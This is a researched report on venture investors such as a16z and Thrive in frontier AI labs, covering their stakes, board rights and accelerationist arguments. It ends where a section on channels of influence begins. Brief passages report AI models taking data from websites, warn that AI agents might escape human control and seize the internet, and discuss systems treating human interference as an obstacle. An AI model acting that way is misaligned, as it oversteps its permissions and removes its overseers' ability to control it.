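# Techno-optimist venture investors in frontier AI labs and their influence on safety

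## The investors, their stakes and their rights

Venture capital firms invest in young private companies in return for shares. Several own parts of frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. Some of these investors also argue publicly that AI development should go faster. The best known is Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Californian firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. By March 2026 it managed at least $90 billion.

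Andreessen argues that technology and markets solve most problems and that slowing them does harm, a view he calls techno-optimism. Accelerationism is the stronger claim that companies and governments should speed up AI development and oppose attempts to slow it. Its online form is called e/acc.

Critics fear that techno-optimist investors weaken a lab's safety posture, meaning what the lab commits to and does about risk in its tests, published frameworks, staffing, delays and positions on regulation. The effect of these investors' beliefs is hard to separate from return pressure, the push towards growth and early release that comes from any investor who wants a profit. The ideology effect is the part of an investor's influence that would disappear if the same money came from someone with the same financial interest but without those beliefs. Both kinds of influence need a channel, and the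 obvious place to look is the investor's shares and the rights attached to them.

### How a venture firm buys into a lab

A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. It raises a fund from pension schemes, university endowments and rich families (the limited partners), and a small group of general partners decides what the fund buys. A fund commonly runs for about ten years, after which the limited partners expect their money back with a profit. The firm typically takes a yearly fee of around 2% and about a fifth of any profit. It owes its legal duty to the fund and its limited partners, whatever the general partners think about the pace of AI development. A general partner who came to think that a lab was moving too fast could say so, but could not lightly sacrifice the fund's returns to slow the lab down.

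The firm can buy new or existing shares. If the lab issues new shares, the cash goes to the lab and pays for chips, data centres and salaries. If employees or earlier investors sell their shares, the cash goes to them instead. Companies often organise such sales as a tender offer, in which a buyer offers a fixed price to everyone eligible to sell. A tender still helps the lab, because staff can sell shares without leaving or waiting for a stock market listing.

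Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, has bought OpenAI shares from both the company and its employees. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital’s first investor letter*, it first backed OpenAI in 2022 at a $29 billion valuation and led a tender the next year at $86 billion. It has since committed about $1 billion more, at valuations of $150 billion and $285 billion. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sellers in the tender were employees. While Thrive was still arranging the deal, The Information estimated that the shares on offer were worth about $1 billion and expected OpenAI to raise billions more by selling new shares separately.

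Sums of that size strain an ordinary fund. Thrive's growth fund held $2.5 billion at the time. The Information pointed to the usual solution, a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company that raises money from investors for a single deal. This lets a firm take a larger position without staking so much of its main fund on one company. A stake reported under a firm's name may therefore belong largely to outsiders who joined only for that deal.

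Each sale of new shares shrinks the percentage that everyone else holds. This is dilution, and the arithmetic is simple. Companies usually announce a post-money valuation, the value of the whole company once the new cash is in. Divide the cash by that valuation and the result is the fraction of the company that the new investors get. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at $157 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, figures that appear in The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). Those rounds sold 4.2% and 13.3% of the company. The March 2026 round in the title sold 14.3%. An investor with 1% of OpenAI just before October 2024 who bought nothing more would have kept

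1% × (1 − 0.042) × (1 − 0.133) × (1 − 0.143) ≈ 0.71%.

The holding would still have grown in value, from about $1.5 billion to about $6.1 billion. This calculation ignores shares that OpenAI gave to staff and any exchange of old interests for new ones, so the true percentage would probably be lower. To keep a full 1% through the March 2026 round alone, the investor would have had to put in another $1.22 billion. Many investors negotiate a right to buy their proportion of each new round, but at these prices the right is expensive to use.

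### What rights come with the shares

Investors in private companies usually get preferred shares, which carry contract rights that ordinary shares lack. A common right is that if the company fails or is sold for a low price, the investor is entitled to get its purchase price back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Other rights give the investor a say in how the company is run.

The strongest of these is a board seat, because directors vote on the largest decisions and can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Firms that invest early often ask for one. In 2012 a16z put $100 million into GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and its partner Peter Levine joined the board. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, and a16z's return was more than $1 billion. A director has legal duties to both the company and the fund that sent him, and these can conflict when a decision that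 protects the company costs its investors money.

A board observer attends meetings but cannot vote. Observers usually see the same papers as directors, so they learn about plans early and can argue about them. They can also invest in a rival, which creates a conflict of interest. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of xAI since February 2026, addressed this conflict in the charter it drew up for its listing. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the company gives up its claim to a range of business opportunities that come to its directors or observers, unless the opportunity reached them solely in their SpaceX role. An investor who funds several AI companies at once can therefore attend its board meetings with less legal risk.

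Protective provisions are contract terms that let investors veto named decisions. They usually cover a sale of the company, a new class of shares that ranks ahead of theirs, changes to the charter and sometimes large debts. Some contracts also require the investors' director to approve a change of chief executive or a new line of business. They do not normally cover product release dates or safety test results. An investor who wanted an earlier release would have to persuade the lab or withhold consent to something else it needed.

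Most of these rights end when a company lists. When SpaceX listed, its preferred shares became ordinary voting shares, and the separate vetoes that remain in its charter belong to a class of stock that Musk controls. Holders of about 12.2 billion shares, including the investors, can still make the company register their shares for public sale, but they could not all sell at once. One group agreed to wait up to 180 days, with earlier release dates for part of their shares, while others accepted limits that run until SpaceX reports its results for the second quarter of 2027.

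Investors can exert influence by selling their shares, but only weakly when demand for a lab's shares exceeds supply. Thrive has begun to sell part of its OpenAI holding. Stanciuc describes the sale as a hedge against Thrive's heavy dependence on one company and does not link it to OpenAI's conduct.

### OpenAI's March 2026 round

The largest of these transactions closed on 31 March 2026, when OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed capital at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) described Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as the anchors of the round and named a16z as a co-lead alongside SoftBank, D. E. Shaw Ventures, MGX, TPG and accounts that T. Rowe Price advises. Thrive and Sequoia Capital took part without leading.

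An investor could co-lead OpenAI's round while buying only a small share of the company. Amazon put in $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, Capital Brief reported, for a total of $110 billion. The remaining $12 billion bought about 1.4% of the company. More than $3 billion of that came from individuals who invested through their banks, which leaves less than $9 billion, or about 1.1%, for all other institutions combined. That includes Microsoft, which invested an amount OpenAI did not disclose, so the share bought by financial investors was smaller still. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking about $10 billion from venture investors a week before the close, which is consistent with the later totals.

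OpenAI listed 24 financial institutions besides SoftBank. If they had split the $9 billion equally, each would have invested $375 million for about 0.04% of OpenAI. A co-lead such as a16z very likely invested more, but even the full $9 billion would have bought about 1.1%. The size of venture funds also limits the stakes they can buy. In January 2026 a16z raised $15 billion across five new funds, meant for many kinds of companies, and all of it would have bought less than 2% of OpenAI at the March price.

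Strategic investors, companies that also sell to the lab or buy from it, invest on a much larger scale than venture firms. By August 2026 Amazon alone owned close to 5% of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Joshua Kushner's Thrive Capital Discloses $215 Million Amazon Stake*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion was due only once OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone. A condition on that much money gives a lab a stronger reason to list quickly than any venture firm could with its own investment.

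Later fundraising has been slower. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026), citing The Information, reports that by early December 2026 OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A lab that struggles to fill a round has more reason to listen to its existing investors, including small ones, so an investor's influence can't be judged by the size of its stake alone.

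Thrive probably owns a small part of OpenAI by the standards of Amazon or Microsoft, but it has led a share sale, invested again in later rounds and built its reputation on the company. Clark and Mascarenhas, in *Why Josh Kushner Became OpenAI's Fundraising Sherpa*, describe Kushner as a fundraiser for OpenAI as much as an investor in it. In December 2025 OpenAI in turn took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that Thrive Capital had set up to start and buy businesses that could gain from AI, beginning with accounting and IT services. OpenAI planned to place its own teams inside those businesses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Takes Stake in Thrive Holdings, Adding to Circular Deals* (2025). Thrive is therefore somewhat like a strategic investor, with an interest in how fast OpenAI's products spread as well as in OpenAI's share price.

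### xAI, now a part of SpaceX

Investors can no longer buy shares in xAI alone, because SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026 and paid in SpaceX shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web (2026), so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. An investor with 1% of xAI received roughly 0.2% of the combined company. Firms that had invested only in SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company, became part-owners of a frontier AI lab without choosing to.

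Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, invested in SpaceX long before xAI existed. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* names it among the top investors, with a16z, Sequoia, Thrive, DFJ Growth, Vy Capital and Valor Equity Partners. Both a16z and Sequoia also invested directly in xAI in 2024, so their SpaceX stakes have several origins. The a16z stake probably grew again in June 2026, when SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in its own shares. Press reports had put a16z's share of Cursor at 10%, which would be $6 billion of SpaceX stock, or about 0.3% of the company at its listing value of some $1.77 trillion.

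Valor is the only one of these investors whose stake has a published size. It holds 4% of SpaceX's economic value, the largest disclosed holding after Musk's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is a long-standing ally of Musk. SpaceX listed on 12 June 2026 and raised $75 billion, with Musk holding about 82% of the votes.

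### Mistral and the newer labs

Venture firms have more influence in the smaller labs. Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, raised its early money mainly from American venture investors. Lightspeed led its first round in June 2023, a16z led the second that December, and General Catalyst led the third in June 2024. A lead investor normally sets a round's price and negotiates its terms, so each of these firms helped decide the conditions on which Mistral raised money.

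a16z has also invested in two younger American labs. It and Sequoia were among the investors who provided the first $1 billion for Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. In 2025, a16z led a $2 billion round for Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati runs with other former OpenAI staff. It was one of the largest first rounds in Silicon Valley's history. At the reported valuation of $12 billion, the round's investors together bought about a sixth of the company. The same $2 billion would have bought 0.23% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation.

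### The stakes side by side

The table shows seven firms' positions in the three labs and the date of the evidence. A dash means that no holding appears in the announcements, filings or press reports, though one may exist.

| Firm | OpenAI | xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) | Mistral | Public stance on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Reported buyer, 2023; co-led the March 2026 round; size undisclosed | Bought in 2024; a top SpaceX investor, 2026 | Led the December 2023 round | Openly accelerationist |
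| Founders Fund | Reported buyer, 2023; not on the March 2026 list | A top SpaceX investor, 2026 | – | Mildly techno-optimist |
| Khosla Ventures | Backer since 2019; not on the March 2026 list | – | – | Mildly techno-optimist |
| Thrive | Bought in 2022, 2023 and later rounds; selling part, August 2026 | A top SpaceX investor, 2026 | – | Silent |
| Sequoia | Reported buyer, 2023; in the March 2026 round | Bought in 2024; a top SpaceX investor, 2026 | – | Silent |
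| Lightspeed | – | Bought in December 2024 | Led the June 2023 round | Silent |
| General Catalyst | – | – | Led the June 2024 round | Mildly techno-optimist |

Khosla Ventures may own more of OpenAI than its absence from the March list suggests. Oninvest's *ChatGPT developer acquires stake in Trump relative's fund* cites the Financial Times as counting it among the lab's largest backers, with Thrive, SoftBank and Microsoft. A firm that bought in 2019 paid far less for each share than later investors did, and later dilution has reduced its percentage stake but had little effect on its gain.

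The evidence for the last column is uneven. It is strong for a16z, because Andreessen wrote in an October 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would cost lives, and the firm campaigns on this point. Founders Fund's partners complained in a 2011 manifesto that technology was advancing too slowly and that venture money was chasing trivial products. That is techno-optimism, but it predates every lab in the table. Vinod Khosla, who founded Khosla Ventures, forecasts that AI will bring great abundance, but he has also argued for keeping the most capable models closed for national security reasons, which put him at odds with Andreessen. Hemant Taneja, the head of General Catalyst, promotes what he calls responsible innovation, so "mildly techno-optimist" is a generous description.

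It is harder to show that an investor has kept quiet than that it has spoken out. Stanciuc describes Thrive as one of the most secretive firms in venture capital. Its first formal letter to its backers, sent in 2026, drew notice for its figures and its remarks on concentration. Sequoia and Lightspeed have partners who write about AI, but neither is known for a firm-wide position on whether to slow it. Sequoia has also spread its investments widely, including a reported $3 billion in Anthropic. None of this shows what partners tell chief executives in private, and a quiet firm may press a lab as hard as an outspoken one.

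### Who sits on the boards

The clearest record is SpaceX's, because a listed company has to name its directors. Five of the directors in its June 2026 prospectus come from the investment business:

- Antonio Gracias, the founder of Valor Equity Partners.
- Luke Nosek, a co-founder of Founders Fund who later left to start another firm, Gigafund.
- Steve Jurvetson, of Future Ventures.
- Randy Glein, of DFJ Growth.
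- Ira Ehrenpreis, of DBL Partners.

None of the five works for a16z, Sequoia or Thrive, though all three firms hold stakes large enough for Morningstar to list. Most of the directors also have ties to Musk's companies that long predate xAI. They hold their seats because of early investments in rockets, and any influence they have over an AI lab came with the merger.

OpenAI's announcement of its March 2026 round did not mention a board seat for any investor. a16z does take board seats at other companies, usually where it invested early or bought a large stake. Since 2020 Andreessen has been on the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange in which a16z was once the largest investor. Levine is a director of Shield AI, which makes military software and drones. The March round fits this pattern, because a firm that buys a fraction of 1% of a company valued at several hundred billion dollars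 has little bargaining power.

### What investors and labs keep private

OpenAI has not published a list of its shareholders. In June 2026 it said it had filed confidentially for a listing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A confidential filing lets the regulator read a prospectus before investors do. The company had not settled on a date and might stay private for longer (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*).

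A public prospectus may not show every investor's stake either. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explained that Anthropic's prospectus named only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders and left out investors who held less than 5% and were not selling. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, and few if any of the venture firms in the table are likely to hold that much. More would become known after a listing, because large investment managers in the United States have to report their holdings in listed companies every quarter. A regulatory filing showed Thrive's purchase of about $215 million of Amazon shares.

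Filings also omit information that bears on safety. Four days after SpaceX listed, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, objecting that the prospectus did not mention the departure of xAI's co-founders after the merger (Bloomberg Law, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, 2026). Buyers of the shares had to learn from the press who was still running the lab, although they could look up Musk's voting power to a tenth of a percentage point.

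More basic facts are missing for OpenAI. Its March announcement did not give the amount invested by any single venture firm, so only an upper limit is known for the stake a16z bought in that round, and its total stake, including earlier purchases, is unknown. OpenAI also did not state which investors, if any, may send an observer to its board meetings or veto a sale of the company.

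## The investors' case for faster AI

Investors' contracts with the labs are mostly secret, but some investors have explained at length why they want AI to move faster. The fullest statements come from a16z. Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) in June, a week after several hundred researchers and executives signed a warning that AI might cause human extinction. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*, he was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which is about technology in general. He and Ben Horowitz then turned the argument into a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024).

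a16z still promotes these ideas. On 1 January 2026 it reissued a conversation in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto. It has also re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a talk about the June essay.

The two founders make five main claims: AI will bring very large benefits, delay leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, the catastrophes people fear are speculative, regulation protects large firms from small ones, and China gains from any American delay. A reader could accept the claims about benefits and China and still want labs to slow down if the danger were serious enough.

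### The size of the benefits

Andreessen argues that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work and to live longer, and that societies have used human intelligence to produce everything from medicine to electricity. He expects AI to add to this intelligence and so improve almost anything that people now do by thinking. He predicts a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, faster wage growth, and fewer deaths in war because commanders would make fewer mistakes. In the manifesto he also argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and he thinks population and resources are running into limits.

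Some evidence since 2023 supports him. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* (2026). In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a formal proof. New drugs still have to go through trials in people, so medical benefits will probably arrive more slowly.

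In marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs objects that Andreessen counts what people have built with intelligence but not what they have destroyed with it. Better advice would not make a war less deadly if the commander wanted to kill more people. Andreessen could answer that his argument requires only that intelligence has done more good than harm, and Jacobs does not dispute the rise in living standards.

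Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. If that holds for AI, a lab's profits are a small fraction of the value it creates, and investors left to themselves will put too little money into it. But a lab whose model helped cause a disaster would also bear only part of the damage, so it would spend too little on preventing one. Nordhaus used American data from the second half of the twentieth century, which can't show which effect is larger for AI.

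Horowitz later said on the All-In podcast, in October 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic threaten whatever assets an investor holds, according to Bao Yilong in *AI泡沫破了吗？* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with such widely shared gains. Customers might still capture most of the value, but in Horowitz's account the two labs could take a great deal of business from existing companies.

Andreessen accuses the pessimists of the lump of labour fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. He argues that when machines make a product cheaper, buyers spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. Workers who use the machines produce more, he says, so employers bid up their pay. In the manifesto he also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything has something worth trading. But that principle does not guarantee a living wage. If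 a bot did the same work for a dollar a day, a human's wage for it would fall towards a dollar. In the essay on a16z's site, Andreessen replies that full automation would bring prices down to virtually zero as well, which is plausible for software but less so for land.

In April 2026, Marc Andreessen called stories of AI job losses "all fake", according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers* (2026). A month later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that bots redo work without complaint and never get sick, and that a programmer would soon supervise thousands of them. Meta cut 8,000 jobs that same week. His remarks don't contradict each other, because bots can replace some employees while the wider economy hires others, but his forecast holds only if that hiring happens.

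### Lives lost to delay

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because better AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He calls causing such deaths "a form of murder". He compares AI to nuclear power, whose slow spread he blames on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. His history is doubtful, since the principle is usually traced to West German law on air pollution, but the example is strong because countries that built coal plants instead of reactors had many more deaths from dirty air.

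Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a critic of Andreessen, accepts that delaying AI harms people. His father died in 2006 of a disease, a few years before researchers found a cure that raised the recovery rate from 50% to 95%, The Decoder reported. When the businessman John Collison asked him in August 2025 whether slowing AI was the big risk, Amodei answered that he had lost relatives this way and understood the stakes (*A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He nonetheless called in September 2026 for labs to slow down.

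The main objection to the manifesto is that Andreessen counts the lives lost to delay and none of the lives that an accident might cost. "Existential risk" appears in it only as one of the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, in a list with "tech ethics" and "risk management". A full count would compare the two. Suppose that having AI a year earlier would prevent D deaths, that a catastrophe would kill N people, and that a year's delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by Δp. Delay then saves lives on balance if

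Δp × N > D.

If a year's delay in AI caused as many deaths as the whole world has each year, roughly 60 million, it would still be worth it if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive by more than 0.75 percentage points. That death toll is far too generous to Andreessen. If the delay caused 2 million deaths, the threshold would be 0.025 points.

Supporters of speed can reply that Δp might be zero or negative. A pause by careful labs could give careless labs the lead, and researchers may learn to make advanced AI safe only by building it. AI might also prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. These are serious replies, but they concern how large the risk is and what lowers it, and Andreessen assumes answers to both questions when he makes his accusation of murder.

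### Whether the feared catastrophes are speculative

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI, unlike living things, did not evolve to fight for survival, and that because it is mathematics and code that people own and control, it has no goals and is no more likely than a toaster to come alive. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what observation would refute it and how anyone would know that danger was approaching.

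A system does not have to be alive to pursue a goal, though. A chess program has no desires, but it works towards checkmate and blocks whatever its opponent tries. The fear is that a more capable system, given a badly chosen goal, would treat human interference in the same way. Calling AI mathematics does not rule out this risk, because a scientist could describe a brain mathematically too. Amodei criticised the "just math" argument at a San Francisco conference in November 2024, as Hays (2024) reported in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument*. Jacobs also notes that Andreessen is inconsistent, describing AI as infinitely compassionate when he discusses its benefits but as only code when he discusses its risks.

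The demand for a testable prediction was fair in 2023, when much of the public argument relied on thought experiments. Warnings have since become more specific. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei warned in September 2026 that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet, perhaps within six months. He presented this only as a possibility, so six months without such an event would count against the warning but not refute it. Mowshowitz wrote in October that OpenAI's models had taken data from various websites and that the company had published further reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

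Such incidents weaken the claim that AI does only what its owners want, but they do not show that extinction is likely, and a techno-optimist could see them as ordinary engineering faults. Progress on safety gives that reading some support. In *AI #191* (2026), Mowshowitz, who is far more worried than Andreessen, described new evidence that the parts of neural networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought, and said it lowered his estimate of the difficulty.

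Andreessen concedes one danger, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes enforcing existing laws, which already ban building bioweapons and robbing banks, and using AI for defence. But punishment comes too late after a large enough attack, and defenders need time to act. In October 2026, for example, a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used on much of the web, a day before the fix was ready. Andreessen also argues that knowledge of how to build AI is already everywhere, and that only a government with totalitarian control over computers could contain it. This argument applies better to models anyone can download than to the newest ones, which only a few companies can afford to train.

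He also considers much safety work censorship. In the June essay, he uses "AI alignment" to mean forcing AI to express approved opinions and compares it with content moderation on social media. Most researchers use the term to mean making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. An investor who confuses the two meanings may think a lab's alignment team does political work.

### Baptists and bootleggers

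In arguing against regulation, Andreessen borrows from the economist Bruce Yandle, who in 1983 tried to explain why American states kept laws banning Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for a rule that also suited the bootleggers.

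Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if costly rules kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He adds his own claim that the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were too big to fail. The largest banks are now much larger, so the reform failed to shrink them, though they might have grown without it.

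The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory explains who supports a rule, but a rule can be good even if the people who profit from it support it. Andreessen accepts this and says the arguments need an answer on their merits. He then describes professional AI safety researchers as people who are "paid to be doomers". By that standard, his own motives need scrutiny too, since he earns more if AI companies grow faster. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to TIME.

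In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz champion start-ups, which they call "Little Tech" in contrast to the established companies of Big Tech. They argue that large companies use regulation to lock in their position, which slows growth and turns politics into a fight over shares of a fixed total. They promise to support politicians who favour start-ups and oppose those who do not, regardless of party. Their goals include nuclear power, more skilled immigration and military contracts for newer companies. They also complain that regulators block large companies from buying start-ups, one of the main ways venture firms make money. Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, points out that most of the nearly $50 million their firm had by then put into political committees went to Fairshake, which the cryptocurrency industry uses.

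The complaint that safety rules entrench the largest labs can be true even if it is self-interested. A safety rule with fixed costs, such as an outside audit, takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers, and whether one California bill's exemptions were good enough became a central dispute in 2024. a16z is also harder to see as the champion of small firms now that it has co-led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If rules do entrench the largest labs, a16z gains on that investment while its start-ups lose.

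Others made the bootlegger argument in 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace. The investor Michael Burry called the proposal self-serving because competitors were catching up (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, 2026). Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, supported independent evaluation but opposed limits that the leading labs negotiate among themselves (Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs*, 2026). In October a leak revealed that Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress. A company writing its own regulation fits the theory well, but Mowshowitz judged the draft weaker than a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, and weaker rules usually do less to keep rivals out.

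### China

Andreessen believes the greatest risk of AI is that China will dominate it. He argues that the Chinese government wants to use AI to control its population and would export that model along with its networks and apps. He recommends Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and wants American AI to spread as fast as possible at home and abroad. In 2024 he and Horowitz again urged the US government to support American technology against "a hostile China".

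Critics reply that winning a race helps only if the winner can control what it has built, and that fear of losing pushes both sides to skip tests. President Trump used the China argument in 2026 when he rejected a slowdown. The investment manager Gene Munster compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. That explains why no company wants to slow down alone, but it is also a reason to seek an agreement that each side can check, which Andreessen does not propose. Supporters of speed doubt that China would keep such an agreement, and their doubt is hard to dismiss unless inspectors can verify how much AI training is happening.

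Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, which fits poorly with his aim because people in China can download an open model on the day of its release. He has answered that Chinese spies have probably penetrated the closed American labs already, so secrecy achieves little. That reply would be weaker if the closed labs improved their security.

### How the investors differ

Vinod Khosla, who shares Andreessen's view of China, thinks losing the AI race is a far greater danger than AI turning on its makers. For that reason he opposed publishing the strongest models. In a public argument with Andreessen in March 2024, he compared publishing them to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project. He is also more worried about jobs than Andreessen. He expects AI to do most of the work in most occupations and thinks governments may have to pay everyone a basic income, an idea Andreessen rejects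 in his manifesto because it would turn people into "zoo animals".

Peter Thiel, of Founders Fund, has funded research on AI risk, but he fears stagnation more. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI was probably about as important as the internet of the late 1990s, which is far less than Andreessen claims. Thiel worries that a future tyrant could use fear of catastrophe to justify a world government. His warning is therefore mainly about how people might respond to AI risk, and it is compatible with the risk being real. His partners at Founders Fund need not share his views.

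Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and trains early-stage start-ups. He shares a16z's dislike of AI rules that burden small developers, but he is more willing to regulate large companies. In March 2025 Y Combinator and a group of start-ups urged the White House to support the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. Andreessen and Horowitz, by contrast, had described the EU as "regulation-crazed".

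Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. He calls himself a "bloomer", an optimist who wants developers to release AI step by step, learn from its use and accept some regulation. He contrasts bloomers with "zoomers", who want AI developed at full speed without interference. His views on regulation differ the most from Andreessen's among these investors, although he also thinks stopping AI would do great harm.

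Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, goes further than any of them. It began online in 2022, and its best-known account, @BasedBeffJezos, belongs to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI risk. Verdon and his fellow writers argue from physics that matter tends to organise itself into systems that use more energy, that markets and technology continue this process, and that people should help it along. Early e/acc texts expressed no special preference for biological minds over artificial ones. Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should want the result.

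Andreessen adopted part of e/acc. In his manifesto he defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and names @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, another e/acc writer, among his "patron saints". He does not use the label "e/acc" there, and he insists that machines serve people and that people will always be their masters. He often used the label on Twitter, according to Fortune (2025). Tan put it in his profile. Khosla, Thiel and Hoffman are not known to have adopted it.

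## The view that investors' beliefs shape the labs

Critics of a16z think that its founders' beliefs affect what happens inside the labs, and that accelerationist owners make a lab less careful than other owners would. Journalists, watchdog groups, safety advocates and a few former insiders argue for versions of this view, although most of them do not distinguish the effect of investors' beliefs from the effect of their desire for profit.

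### Who holds the view

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has published a detailed case against a16z, *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), which surveys 18 of the firm's investments. One is Doublespeed, which uses racks of phones to run fake social media accounts that advertise products. Johnston argues that the investments "reveal the lines that a16z is willing to cross". He adds that the light regulation a16z favours would raise its profits. A firm that cared only about profit would therefore favour it too.

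The Midas Project also worked on *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of concerns about OpenAI's leadership and culture. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) accuses OpenAI of turning from an "idealistic nonprofit into an unaccountable Big Tech giant". Fortune (2025) reported that the groups behind the collection wanted reforms as the company moved to a more profit-driven model, a complaint more about money than philosophy.

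John O'Farrell was the first general partner a16z hired, and he resigned in May 2025. In *I was a V.C. Partner. We Can’t Let Silicon Valley Buy Democracy*, O'Farrell (2026) accuses his former colleagues of spending on elections to frighten legislators out of regulating AI. He sums up their message as "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He still has money in a16z's funds, which hold large positions in AI, so he has little financial reason to say this. But his criticism is about politics, and he does not claim that a16z has changed how any lab tests a model.

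Former OpenAI staff mostly blame something other than investors' beliefs. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that a group of them complained in 2024 that OpenAI put profits and growth first, and quotes the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describing the company as "recklessly racing to be the first there". Wired's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers Warn SpaceX Investors of AI Safety Risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI employees who had founded a watchdog group argued in May 2026 that investors deserved more information about xAI's safety practices before SpaceX listed. Their appeal makes sense only if ordinary shareholders would press for more care once they knew more. The view that investors' beliefs shape the labs needs a similar assumption, that whoever would otherwise have owned the accelerationists' shares would have pressed for more care.

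Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* presents techno-optimism as a political programme whose followers want venture profits almost untaxed and venture portfolios almost unregulated. If that is right, investors' beliefs and financial interests favour the same actions, which makes it hard to test whether their beliefs shape the labs. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, doubts that belief explains a16z's politics at all and thinks its founders wanted access and power. A clean test needs a case where belief and profit conflict, such as an accelerationist firm refusing a profitable stake in a lab because the lab was too cautious.

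### The channels

An investor's beliefs can affect a lab only through what the investor does or what the lab's founders expect the investor to do. Critics have pointed to six ways this could happen. The table lists the evidence that would support or weaken the case for each.

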